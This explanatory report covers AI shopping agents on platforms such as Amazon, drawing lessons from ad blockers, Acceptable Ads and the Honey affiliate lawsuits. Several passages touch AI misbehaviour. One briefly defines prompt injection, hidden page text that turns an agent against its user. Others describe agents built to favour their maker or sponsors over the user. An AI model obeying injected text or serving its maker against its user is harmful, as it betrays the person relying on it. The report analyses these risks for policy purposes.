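# AI agents that act for users on other companies' platforms: lessons from ad blockers, third-party clients and scraping lawsuits

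## What does it mean for software to act for its user?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for a user by browsing, calling tools or buying. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model, but it returns text and waits for the next prompt. *Designing Loyalty*, by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, explains that the user gives an agent a goal and the agent picks the steps. People now use agents to shop, search and read on platforms. Platforms are services such as Amazon or Google that connect users with sellers, publishers or other users and set the terms for their interactions. They earn much of their money by steering visitors, and an agent that searches and chooses for a visitor makes that steering harder.

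### The browser as a user agent

The idea that software should work for the person using it is older than the web. Engineers have called email programs "mail user agents" since at least the late 1980s, and they later used "user agent" for web browsers. A browser requests a page from a website, receives text, images and code, and assembles them on the user's machine. It can therefore enlarge the type, translate the text, read it aloud or leave out the ads, even if the website's owner objects.

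Website owners have never fully accepted this. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an Educated Guesswork blog post by a technologist who used to work at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes a long-running tension. Sites want the browser to render exactly what they send, including ads, while users want to decide what they see. The author openly sides with users and thinks most people who build browsers do too.

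The fullest recent statement of that view is W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note from the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. It defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, including generative AI systems that summarise pages or perform actions there. Such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of every other party, including the company that made the software. The maker may charge for the product but may not obstruct users who want to switch to a rival. Neither the consortium nor its members endorse notes of this kind, so this is a professional norm, considerably weaker than the legal duties of a fiduciary such as a trustee or a lawyer.

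An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. A lawyer in a dispute represents one principal, while a matchmaker goes between two. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) sorts intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between, whose interests they advance, and how far they determine what the parties can do. The paper describes today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and also design the marketplace where everyone else meets. A browser that meets the W3C definition is close to the opposite, because it represents only the user.

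### What a platform loses when an agent does the looking

Most of a shopping platform's sources of income depend on what the visitor sees. The platform charges sellers a commission on each sale, sells them prominent places in the search results, and collects data on what people look at and buy. Its ranking determines which products get noticed, so sellers will pay to move up.

Amazon took in $19.64 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). In the same quarter, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $8.7 billion for its North American segment and $1.6 billion for its international one, the two segments outside cloud computing. Advertising revenue can't simply be subtracted from operating income because revenue isn't profit, but the figures give a sense of how much money could depend on paid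 placement.

When a shopper searches Amazon for "electric kettle", some of the results are ads. The best public numbers on these ads come from *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024), which draws on more than a million Amazon searches in 2022. On a computer, the first page usually has 60 places, and sellers have paid for 12 of them, most often including the top four. Sellers bid for a keyword, and the winner of each place pays the next-highest bid for each click, whether or not a sale follows. For the median keyword, the typical winning bid was $1.11. Amazon's commission on most products was 15% or 17%. The sponsored products near the top cost 16% more, on average, than the organic ones around them, which Amazon's algorithm ranks without payment.

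These are averages across many products, not kettle data, but they are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the organic kettle costs $30, a click costs $1.11, and one click in five leads to a sale. (The one in five is an assumption, made only for the arithmetic.)

| Per kettle sold | Organic | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper pays | $30.00 | $34.80 |
| Commission at 15% | $4.50 | $5.22 |
| Click fees | $0 | $5.55 |
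| Amazon receives | $4.50 | $10.77 |
| Seller keeps, before the cost of the kettle | $25.50 | $24.03 |

Now suppose the shopper sends an agent to find a good kettle at a low price, and the agent skips the sponsored rows. If the two kettles are equally good, the shopper saves $4.80 and Amazon loses $6.27. The seller who bought the ad loses the sale to the seller of the unsponsored kettle, but doesn't have to pay for a click.

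In Yu's data, the average ratings of sponsored and organic products near the top of the page differed by less than 0.02 stars, although sellers can manipulate ratings. The sponsored products had also been on Amazon for about a year less and had fewer reviews. Some will be good new products that the ranking algorithm still ranks too low, and ads help their sellers get noticed. An agent shopping for a kettle would miss these products if it skipped every sponsored listing, so it would do better to ignore the label and judge each kettle on its merits.

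The first shoppers to use an ad-skipping agent probably come out ahead, but the gain could shrink or reverse once most shoppers have one. Yu modelled shoppers, sellers and the platform, then simulated Amazon without sponsored places. With Amazon's commission held fixed, consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) rose by 12.6%, sellers' profits rose by 14.1% and Amazon's revenue fell by 14.8%. But Amazon would not hold its commission fixed, and when the model let it respond, the commission rose by 4.7 percentage points and consumer surplus ended 4.3% below where it started. Shoppers still gained in nearly 40% of the markets. The simulation removes ads for everyone at once and predates shopping agents, so it is only a loose guide to their effects.

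Field experiments elsewhere also give mixed results. *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* reports on an unnamed shopping platform that hid all search ads from 3% of its visitors. The ads reduced the total number of transactions, but the platform still made money on them because the ad revenue more than covered the lost commissions. This is direct evidence of the conflict of interest, because the platform profits from a page on which fewer people find something to buy. By contrast, Columbia Business School's *Online Shopping Insights* (2025) describes an eight-day trial with about 1.2 million users of the marketplace Flipkart, in which sponsored listings outperformed organic ones for clothing and shoes. Sponsored listings did poorly for electronics, which the researchers attribute to such products being easy to describe and measure. A kettle seems closer to electronics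 than to clothing in this respect, since it can be described by its capacity, wattage and price.

Amazon itself gives different reasons for objecting. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, its lawyer Kaba (2025) told Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, that Amazon had spent billions on a shopping experience designed to help customers find what suits them. He argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and did not offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. He also raised security concerns. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides text in a web page that a language model mistakes for an instruction from its user, which can turn the agent against that user.

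The security risk is real, and nobody has a complete defence against it. According to Educated Guesswork, though, it probably doesn't explain the dispute, since flaws in ordinary browsers can do at least as much damage and shops don't usually sue over those. The argument about the shopping experience is weaker still, because someone who installs an AI browser and sends it to Amazon has chosen that experience over Amazon's. Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about ads and upselling than about customers (Semafor, *Perplexity cries 'bully' over Amazon's legal threats*, 2025). Both companies have a financial interest in what counts as acting for the user.

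### Three ways in

How much a platform can do about an agent depends heavily on how the agent reaches it.

**Through the user's own browser.** Comet works this way. The most detailed public description is EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital-rights group filed in court on Perplexity's side. In outline:

1. The user logs in to Amazon as usual. Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters by which it will recognise that user on later visits.
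2. The user types an instruction to the assistant inside the browser.
3. The assistant sends the instruction, with some information about the page on screen, to Perplexity's servers, where the model runs.
4. The model works out the next action, such as opening a listing or pressing a button, and sends it back.
5. The browser carries out the action on the user's computer, and the cycle repeats.

Only the browser contacts Amazon, so Amazon receives a request from the customer's own computer, with the customer's own cookie. The request also includes a user-agent string, the line of text that identifies the browser, and Comet sends the same one as Google Chrome. Vivaldi and Brave mostly use Chrome's string too, because sites often treat unfamiliar browsers worse. But Perplexity also had a more specific reason not to identify its assistant. It declined to use a string that would have let Amazon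 recognize and block the assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

EFF says the user's password stays on the user's device and is not sent to Perplexity. Kaba pointed out that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords. Both can be true, since Perplexity may have reserved a right that its software does not use.

**From the maker's cloud servers.** Here the browser runs on a machine that the agent's maker controls, while the user watches or waits for the result. The platform sees traffic from a data centre instead of someone's home, which makes the agent easier to spot. Some makers also identify themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser cryptographically signs each request so that a site can check that it comes from ChatGPT. A draft standard, IETF's *HTTP Message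 Signatures for Bots* (2026), would extend this to other agents. A site could then identify an agent by the web address where it publishes its keys, and log, limit, allow or block it. The signature does not identify the person the agent is working for, which is a gap because, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* notes, such an agent acts for individual users, unlike a bot that gathers data for the company that runs it.

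The password question is harder when the browser runs remotely on the maker's hardware. The cookies that keep the user logged in are stored there, and any password the user types passes through that hardware even if nobody stores it. An earlier Perplexity feature did not use the customer's login at all. According to Kaba, it placed orders through a handful of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult for customers.

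Outsiders often cannot tell what an agent does with login details. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to capture customers' login details. Meta said the agent cannot see them (The News International, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts*).

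An agent can use a platform's official interface instead of loading its web pages. An API lets other software read a platform's data or act on the platform, usually under conditions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to call external tools, including ones that platforms provide. The agent sends a structured request, such as one for kettles under $40, and gets back a list of products and prices.

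On this route, the agent's maker typically doesn't handle the password. The user signs in on the platform's own page, and the platform issues a token, a string that lets the agent do certain things and that the platform can cancel. This arrangement is the best for security, and it gives the platform the most control. The platform knows which developer is calling and why, and it decides which products to return, in what order, and whether to include paid ones. It also sets the terms of use. Amazon offers an API to its affiliates, websites that send it customers, but Educated Guesswork found that the terms forbid apps that "emulate Amazon's own shopping app functionality", which is more or less what a shopping agent does.

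### Loyalty and access

Whether one of these agents is loyal to its user and whether a platform allows it access are separate questions that are easily confused. An agent is loyal if it follows its user's interests when they conflict with those of its maker, a sponsor or a platform.

Perplexity's public defence of Comet blurred two questions: whether the agent works for its user, and whether Amazon should let it in. "Your user agent works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon," the company wrote, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. If true, that is a reason to want Comet let in, but gaining access would not show that Comet works for its user. Even an agent that runs in the user's own browser, and so looks like the user's own tool, may not work for the user. Educated Guesswork points out that nothing in the design stops the agent's maker from sending the browser commands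 that the user never asked for.

An agent that ranks kettles purely by its user's wishes is loyal to that user, but it is of little use on a site that blocks it. An agent can also have access without being loyal, and Kapoor and colleagues expect this to be the normal case. They use the term "platform agents" for agents that platform companies control and design to serve the companies' own interests. Such an agent can use its owner's site freely, but it could favour the owner's products or those of sellers who buy ads. This was a forecast based on how platforms already behave, not a finding about a particular agent.

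The two questions do affect each other, because a platform that can refuse an agent can also set conditions for admitting it. The platform might reasonably ask the agent to identify itself, which does the user little harm. It might also ask the agent to show sponsored kettles first. If the agent's maker accepts that condition, the agent gets access, but its user may spend more on a kettle.

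## How did ad blockers survive?

An ad blocker is a program, usually a browser extension, that keeps ads off the pages its user visits. It serves the user at the site owner's expense, much as a shopping agent does when it skips sponsored listings, but it has rarely needed the owner's permission. Publishers have fought ad blockers with code and in court, but the blockers are still widely used.

About 1.1 billion people, or 30% of internet users, used an ad blocker at the end of 2025, according to eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026). Eyeo makes Adblock Plus, so it has reason to prefer a high figure. It also counts everyone who has chosen a product with ad blocking as a feature, including some browsers and VPNs. Survey figures are similar, though. The research firm GWI found that 21% of consumers worldwide use a blocker regularly and another 11% occasionally, according to EMARKETER's *FAQ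 on ad blocking*. All the recent growth has been on phones. Eyeo counts 629 million mobile users, up 27% since 2023, and 448 million desktop users, down 4%.

### Two kinds of rule

Ad blockers work from filter lists, which are shared rules about what to block or hide. AdBlock, a major blocker, describes EasyList as the primary list that most blockers use. Volunteers have maintained EasyList since 2005, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. Anyone can read the list, propose a change, or copy it and run their own version, as *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) explains in its comparison of ad blockers with other software that promised to act for its users.

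When someone opens a news article, the browser first downloads an HTML file, which contains the article's text and instructions to fetch other things, such as photos from the publisher's server and ads from an advertising company's server. A blocker can step in at two points.

It can stop the browser from fetching the ad. This rule follows an example in the documentation of Extension.js, a toolkit for building extensions:

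`||annoying-banners.example^`

The two bars match the start of a domain name and its subdomains, such as `cdn.annoying-banners.example`. The caret marks where the name has to end, so the rule doesn't match `annoying-banners.example.org`. When a page requests something from the listed domain, the blocker cancels the request, so the browser never downloads the ad. This saves data and screen space.

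The blocker can also let the ad arrive and then hide it. Adblock Plus gives this example:

`example.com,example.net##.advert`

The part before the `##` names the sites where the rule applies. The part after it selects page elements, here everything that the site's code puts in the class "advert". The browser downloads these elements but doesn't display them. Hiding rules are useful for ads that come from the same server as the article, and for the empty boxes that blocked ads leave behind.

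Volunteer lists contain unused rules and mistakes. Gamba and colleagues cite research that found that roughly 90% of EasyList's request-blocking rules did nothing in ordinary browsing, and that mistakes could stay in the list for weeks or months. In 2016 a faulty entry in an Adblock Plus list hid some of the journalism on a website owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, which later used the episode in court.

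### How websites fought back

Many publishers tried to detect blockers and turn their users away. A typical detection script adds bait to the page, such as an empty element with an ad-like name, and checks a moment later whether it is still visible. If the bait has disappeared, the site asks the visitor to turn the blocker off, and may withhold the article until they do. In the studies that Gamba and colleagues review, about 6–7% of high-traffic sites used some form of detection.

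The volunteers who maintain the filter lists wrote rules against the known detection scripts. Some rules leave the bait unblocked or hide the message. Others insert a small piece of code, called a scriptlet, into the page so that the detection script doesn't detect the ad blocker. When the publishers' suppliers changed their scripts, the volunteers updated the rules.

Walls also had an economic problem, because readers who left didn't see any ads either. Gamba and colleagues describe field experiments at Forbes in which hard walls reduced engagement overall, especially among less loyal readers. Showing less intrusive ads to people with blockers kept more of the audience and gradually led some of them to exempt the site from blocking.

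Some sites disguised where content came from. A news site can create an address such as `metrics.news.example` and use the domain name system, the internet's address book, to point it at a tracking company. A rule that blocks the tracking company's own domain then doesn't match the address. In 2019, according to *SoK*, the blocker uBlock Origin began looking up where such addresses lead. It did this only on Firefox, because Chrome gives extensions no way to make the lookup. A blocker's ability to resist a website therefore depended partly on the browser.

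Ads on YouTube have been harder to block than those on any newspaper's site. In 2023 YouTube began warning viewers who used blockers, and for some of them it stopped playback after three videos unless they allowed ads or paid for its ad-free subscription. Volunteers updated the blockers' rules and YouTube updated its code, sometimes more than once a day. In June 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock, an extension that skips sponsored passages in videos, reported that YouTube was testing a way to splice ads into videos on its servers before sending them. This leaves a blocker with no separate ad request to cancel and no separate element to hide.

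YouTube can be tougher on ad blockers because viewers often can't get a particular video elsewhere. It also belongs to Google, which makes Chrome.

### Axel Springer v. Eyeo

Axel Springer, which publishes *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo in 2014 and asked the courts to ban Adblock Plus as unfair competition. IPKat's *German FCJ declares AdBlock Plus legal* (2018) describes the three rulings that followed. The regional court in Cologne rejected the claim. The appeal court agreed with Springer only that Eyeo put undue pressure on advertisers by charging some of them to let their ads through. In April 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo. It reasoned that users decide whether to install a blocker, so Eyeo interferes with a publisher's business only indirectly, and it did not consider indirect interference unfair.

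Springer then turned to copyright. German law gives the owner of a computer program the exclusive right to copy and alter it, and Springer argued that its web pages are programs. After downloading a page's HTML file, the browser converts it into a tree of page elements, builds another structure for colours and positions, and merges them into what appears on the screen. Adblock Plus leaves the downloaded file as it is but changes these structures. According to Springer, they are still its program in a different form, so changing them without permission infringes its copyright.

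Two Hamburg courts rejected this argument, in 2022 and 2023. The higher court held that the structures are temporary products of the browser, and that Adblock Plus affects how the page's code runs without altering the code itself.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Werbeblocker IV* decision of 31 July 2025 set aside the part of that judgment on altering the program. The court considered the Hamburg judges' reasoning unclear and partly contradictory, because they had also found that the blocker overwrites some commands and directly changes code. It also said they had failed to address Springer's argument about bytecode, an intermediate code that the browser's internal engines turn into instructions for the processor. The court did not hold that ad blocking infringes copyright, but changing bytecode could be an infringement if bytecode is a protected form of the program.

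The case went back to Hamburg, where Springer has to get past a series of questions:

1. Does the page contain code, or produce bytecode, that copyright protects as a computer program?
2. Does Adblock Plus alter that code, or make an altered copy of it?
3. Does Springer hold the exclusive rights? eyeo's *German court decision* points out that much of a typical page, including many ad scripts, is open source or belongs to companies such as Google.
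4. Did Springer consent to the change, or does a legal exception allow it?
5. Is Eyeo responsible for what its users do?

There appears to have been no new ruling by early December 2026. Eyeo has some support on the first two questions from an October 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, issued after the Hamburg appeal. That case concerned Action Replay, software for cheating at Sony console games. The court held that the EU directive protects the text of a program's source code and object code (the version a processor can run) but not what the program does. Springer replies that Action Replay only changed data the game was using, whereas a blocker changes code.

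Eyeo warns that a win for Springer would put ordinary browser features at risk, such as changing the font size. Eyeo has a stake in the outcome, but Hamburg's regional court raised a similar concern about switching off JavaScript and blocking pop-ups. An AI browser that rearranges or removes parts of a page on the user's machine would presumably face the same claim, since it changes the same structures. The 2018 ruling would help such a browser more, because its user also chooses to install it.

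### The browser maker steps in

Google has limited ad blockers more than any publisher has, by changing Chrome. Every browser extension includes a manifest, a file that lists what the extension may do. In late 2018, Google announced a new version of the format, Manifest V3, along with a new way for extensions to handle network requests.

Under Manifest V2, blockers used an interface called webRequest. The browser held each request while the blocker's own code decided whether to allow, change or cancel it, using whatever logic the developer had written. The replacement, declarativeNetRequest, requires the blocker to supply its rules in advance. The browser does the matching, so the blocker can't use its own code to decide on each request as it occurs.

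The new interface also limits the number of rules. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, gives the limits as 30,000 predefined rules for one extension and 330,000 for all the extensions in a browser together. According to Google's *Content filtering*, an extension can add up to 30,000 more while running, but at most 5,000 of those can do more than simple actions such as blocking or allowing a request. Google set the limits lower at first and raised them after talking to the developers of ad blockers.

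Google had a serious security reason for the change. Extensions with the old powers could read much of their users' traffic, and some had stolen data or inserted their own ads. Google's reference page for the new interface, *chrome.declarativeNetRequest*, explains that an extension can now block a request without seeing its content. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reports critics' view that the security case can't be separated from Google's business, which earned an estimated $239.5 billion from advertising in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration counted, and the change would help Google's ad business even if security were Google's only motive.

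According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the company stopped accepting new V2 extensions in January 2022, switched off installed ones for all ordinary Chrome users in July 2025, and removed the last of them from its extension store on 31 August 2026. CyberInsider reported that uBlock Origin was among the last removed. It had more than 34 million Chrome users in August 2024. Its developer, Raymond Hill, offers a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite, that works within the new limits.

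The effects went beyond Chrome because many other browsers use Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and get their extensions from Google's store. Microsoft's Edge is also dropping V2 extensions this year, according to Gizchina's *Another Decent Web Browser Deprecates Manifest V2, Breaks Ad Blockers!* (2026). Brave also uses Chromium but now distributes uBlock Origin from its own servers, and Firefox still supports the full version.

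Gamba and colleagues write that the change substantially reduced what blockers can do, though they acknowledge that developers disagree about the practical effect. The best available measurement, *Privacy vs. Profit*, found little or no loss in blocking. It compared the V2 and V3 versions of four blockers (Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin) on 114 websites that carry ads. Starting in November 2024, the researchers visited each site ten times with each version and counted the ads and trackers that got through. On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per page, and neither difference was statistically significant. In 14 of 100 screenshot comparisons, the V3 version left an empty placeholder that the V2 version had removed, while the reverse happened twice.

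This is reassuring, but it doesn't quite prove that nothing changed. Working back from the reported p-value, the margin of error on the ad count is roughly plus or minus 0.8 ads per page, while the median number of ads blocked was only a little over two. (The true margin is probably narrower, because the test didn't account for both versions visiting the same sites.) More importantly, the study left out sites that try to defeat ad blockers, and it didn't test video ads. YouTube, for example, tries to defeat ad blockers and shows video ads. These are the cases where a blocker most needs to adapt quickly and where static rules seem most likely to fall short.

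So Google's power over blockers is greater than the loss measured so far. A publisher can respond to blockers only on its own pages, while a browser maker decides what every extension can do on every site and can change those rules without going to court. Axel Springer has been suing since 2014, and Adblock Plus is still available in every major extension store, whereas Google removed a blocker with tens of millions of users from its own store. Since 2019, Chrome's built-in filter has also removed the worst kinds of ad under a standard Google helped to write, so the largest seller of online ads helps decide which ads are acceptable.

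People can leave Chrome, which limits what Google can do to ad blockers. Anyone who wants the full uBlock Origin can install Firefox or Brave in a few minutes. But they have to know about the problem and care enough to switch, and somebody has to keep paying for a rival browser.

### What publishers lose

Publishers have a reasonable complaint. Reporting costs money, ads pay for much of it, and someone who blocks the ads reads the article without helping to fund it. If enough people do this, the publisher will either produce less or show more ads to everyone else, which gives those readers a reason to install a blocker too.

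The main evidence for this comes from Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2018). *The Effect of Ad Blocking on Website Traffic and Quality* compares changes in traffic at sites where larger and smaller shares of visitors blocked ads. Each additional percentage point of blocking went with a 0.67% fall in traffic over 35 months. The affected sites also published less over time, which fits with their having less money to spend on content.

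Ad blocking reduces both a site's traffic and the share of visits that earn ad revenue, and the two losses compound. If 20% of a site's visitors start to block ads and the effect on traffic scales up in proportion, traffic falls by about 13%. A fifth of the remaining visits bring in no ad revenue, so the site ends up with about 31% fewer visits that earn money.

I would treat the 0.67% as a rough estimate from the mid-2010s. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so sites with many ad-blocking visitors may have been losing their audience for other reasons, such as younger people moving to apps. Ryan also worked for PageFair, which supplied the data and sold publishers ways around ad blockers. Neither point refutes the result, and the drop in published content makes it more believable.

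 Its direction is more secure than its size.

Studies of individual users have found results more favorable to blockers. Yan, Miller and Skiera (2022), in *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?*, followed nearly 80,000 registered users of a news site and found that people who adopted a blocker then read 21% to 43% more articles there, mostly because they came back more often. This is consistent with Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, because a reader can enjoy a site more in the months after installing a blocker while the site slowly loses the income that pays for its articles. The finding does suggest that the extra visits are worth something to a publisher with another source of income, such as subscriptions.

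The evidence on how ad blockers affect shopping is mixed. In *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior* (Frik, Haviland and Acquisti, 2020), 212 people searched for and bought products in a laboratory, some with ads and some without. Blocking ads did not significantly change the prices they paid, the time they took or their satisfaction. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Online Consumer Behavior* (Todri, 2022) used data on real purchases and estimates that blockers reduce online spending by $14.2 billion a year. People with blockers bought less from brands they hadn't tried before. That hurts new sellers, and shopping agents would hurt them in the same way if they skipped every sponsored listing. But lower spending is not necessarily bad for shoppers.

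Advertisers may even benefit from ad blocking. *The Drivers and Consequences of Ad Blocking*, a marketing paper that eyeo draws on, argues that blocking makes advertising more effective because people who block ads are poor targets anyway. Eyeo reports that when sites force banner ads on these people, they spend 10% to 20% less time on the page and give the banners less attention.

### Why blocking kept working

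A blocker's code runs on the user's machine, after the site has sent the page. The site can guess that something has removed its ads, but it can't make the browser restore them. This protection depends on the browser, so Chrome's Manifest V3 mattered a great deal, and the survival of Firefox and Brave matters even to people who have never used them.

An ad blocker also works without an account, a key or an API, so a publisher has nothing to revoke. The publisher can refuse to serve readers who use one, but then it loses those readers. The threat of refusal is more effective when readers have no good alternative, as on YouTube, or have something to lose. A shopping agent is more vulnerable than an ad blocker because it usually needs the customer's account to buy anything, and the platform can suspend that account.

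Finally, the volunteers pool their work in EasyList. When one person notices a new ad format and writes a rule, it can block that format for millions of people within days. Publishers can also read the list and test their evasions against it, but they have to keep doing so, site by site. An AI agent that skips ads has no obvious equivalent to this shared list. It identifies ads using a model that one company trains and can change, and users can't inspect the model's criteria line by line or copy them and maintain their own version.

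## Why did some ad blockers end up serving advertisers?

Publishers couldn't make readers give up ad blockers, but since 2011 the larger ones have been able to pay the maker of Adblock Plus to let their ads through. Other software that promised to work for its users has also taken money from companies whose interests can conflict with the users'. Honey, PayPal's coupon finder, earns commissions from shops, and Avast, an antivirus company, sold its users' browsing data. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator starts to serve the industry it regulates, and something similar can happen to software that acts for users.

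### Acceptable Ads

Adblock Plus blocks most ads, but its Acceptable Ads program allows those on an allowlist. An ad qualifies if it meets criteria for size, placement, animation and labelling. According to *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact* (Roongta, Jose and colleagues, 2025), ads may cover at most 15% of what is visible when the page loads, and at most 25% further down. The criteria don't test whether an ad's claims are true. The program is on by default, so users who want no ads have to turn it off.

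About 90% of participants pay nothing, according to Acceptable Ads. Adblock Plus says it charges only companies that would gain more than 10 million ad impressions (showings of an ad) a month. If 5% of a site's visitors block ads, the site needs 200 million impressions a month to reach that threshold. Above it, the fee is a share of the extra revenue, 30% according to The Next Web (2015).

Suppose a site at the threshold earns $2 per thousand impressions. The recovered ads would bring in $20,000 a month, of which Eyeo would take $6,000 and the site would keep $14,000. Eyeo earns nothing from a reader who turns Acceptable Ads off, so it has a financial reason to keep the program on by default. Fortune (2016) reported that Google and Amazon were also paying Adblock Plus large, undisclosed sums.

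Eyeo has a reasonable defence of its Acceptable Ads program. Adblock Plus is free to its users, so someone else has to pay for development. The program gives sites a reason to show milder ads, because otherwise they would earn nothing from these readers. Participants can't pay to avoid the criteria, and eyeo's *Changes to the Acceptable Ads Standard* describes the committee that owns the criteria as independent.

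Critics object most to Acceptable Ads being on by default. In 2024 eyeo counted 400 million users who "consent" to the program, but leaving a default setting alone is weak evidence of consent. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of Chrome store reviews in which 139 of 150 expressed dissatisfaction with the program. Annoyed people write more reviews, though, so this doesn't show what most users think. Gamba and colleagues argue that the program shifted the debate from whether anyone could block advertising to which formats qualify and at what price.

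Some sites also break the rules. A researcher at NC State University kept seeing ads that seemed to violate the standard, so he and his colleagues checked the 10,000 domains that had agreed to it. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), which apparently describes the same study, reports that 10% violated the standard by using formats such as pop-ups and autoplaying videos.

### What Adblock Plus users see

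Roongta and colleagues at New York University studied the content of the ads that Adblock Plus lets through. In October 2024 they sent automated browsers to a pool of 1,500 websites, half of them from the allowlist. Some browsers had Adblock Plus at its default settings and others had no ad blocker. The researchers ran the comparison from the US and from Germany without logging in, and from the US with Google accounts for a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old.

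They then drew 150 ads at random from each of the eight resulting sets, and four trained annotators judged each ad. An ad counted as problematic if at least two annotators gave it the same label, such as deceptive claims, manipulative design or political content.

| Scenario | Problematic, no ad blocker | Problematic, Adblock Plus | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, not logged in | 23% | 40% | 17.6 |
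| Germany, not logged in | 34% | 39% | 5.3 (not significant) |
| US, adult account | 35% | 44% | 9.6 |
| US, under-18 account | 26% | 47% | 21.8 |

On average, the share of ads that were problematic was 13.6 percentage points higher with Adblock Plus, at about 43% compared with 30% without it. NYU Tandon's press summary, *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds*, misleadingly reports that users encounter "13.6% more problematic content". The share rose by more than that in relative terms, but pages also showed fewer ads with Adblock Plus. If it removed more than about 31% of ads, its users saw fewer problematic ads in total.

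Another reason for caution is that political ads drove much of the increase for the logged-in accounts, and the researchers collected the ads just before a US presidential election. The adult figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives them as 44% and 50% elsewhere. Still, the increases for logged-out US users and for the under-18 account are large enough to take seriously.

The cause is unclear. Ad exchanges are automated markets where advertisers bid for space on a page. The exchanges that appeared only when Adblock Plus was running slightly reduced the share of problematic ads. But on 12 common exchanges from the allowlist, the share rose from 49% to 67% when the browser had Adblock Plus. A language model labelled the ads for this part of the analysis. The exchanges may detect the blocker and show its users worse ads. Or blocking trackers may make a visitor less valuable to advertisers,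 so cheaper and worse ads win the auction. Either way, Eyeo's fee depends on the ads' revenue, which can be just as high when the ads are misleading.

### Honey's commissions

Honey is a free browser extension that offers to look for coupon codes when its user reaches a shop's checkout. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion. It earns money through affiliate marketing, in which shops pay reviewers and other people who send them customers. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) explains how that works:

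1. A reviewer gets a link to the shop that contains an affiliate ID, a string that identifies the reviewer.
2. A reader clicks the link, and the browser stores the ID in a cookie.
3. When the reader buys something, the shop reads the ID and pays that reviewer a commission, which can be as much as 40% of the price.

If a shopper has clicked several affiliate links, most shops pay the whole commission to the owner of the last one. Online creators who are suing PayPal allege that its Honey extension exploited this by opening a hidden tab for a couple of seconds when a shopper clicked on its pop-up at checkout, and replacing the creator's ID with its own. They say that, at least until December 2024, this happened even when Honey had found no coupon and the shopper was only closing the pop-up. Their expert made two test purchases through one creator's link to Dell, and the creator received a commission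 only for the one made without Honey.

On a $30 kettle with an assumed 5% commission, the reviewer would lose $1.50 to Honey. The shopper pays $30 either way and has no reason to notice. PPC Land's *PayPal fails to compel arbitration in Honey affiliate commission lawsuit* reports that Honey had also sponsored about 5,000 videos on 1,000 YouTube channels, so some creators may have promoted the software that took their commissions.

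Affiliate networks, which run these schemes for shops, require extensions to "stand down" when another affiliate's ID is already there. The creators allege that Honey obeyed this rule when its user looked like a tester and ignored it for ordinary shoppers. It allegedly checked signals such as the age of the account and whether the browser had visited an affiliate network's own site, according to PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026). PayPal responded that the code predated its purchase of Honey, seemed to affect less than 0.1% of traffic and was no longer active. MegaLag, the YouTuber who first investigated Honey, disputes the percentage. PayPal's figure has no date, and it is weak evidence about earlier years because Honey kept the rules on its servers and could change whom they affected at any time.

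### Coupons and the courts

Shoppers have a different complaint. Honey advertised that it would find the best discount codes, but it allegedly let partner shops control which codes it offered and leave out better ones. A shopper who relied on Honey might then have paid more than one who kept searching. This complaint is closer to the worry about AI shopping agents because it is about users losing money.

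None of these claims has gone to trial. In the creators' case, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed an earlier complaint in November 2025 but allowed every claim in the revised one to proceed in June 2026. The Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* gives a tentative trial date of late 2027. One issue is whether shoppers who installed Honey also gave it permission to overwrite the IDs. A New York court dismissed computer-fraud claims against a similar extension, RetailMeNot, because shoppers had chosen to use it during the purchase. Freeman found Honey's case different because Honey allegedly acted even when a shopper was dismissing it.

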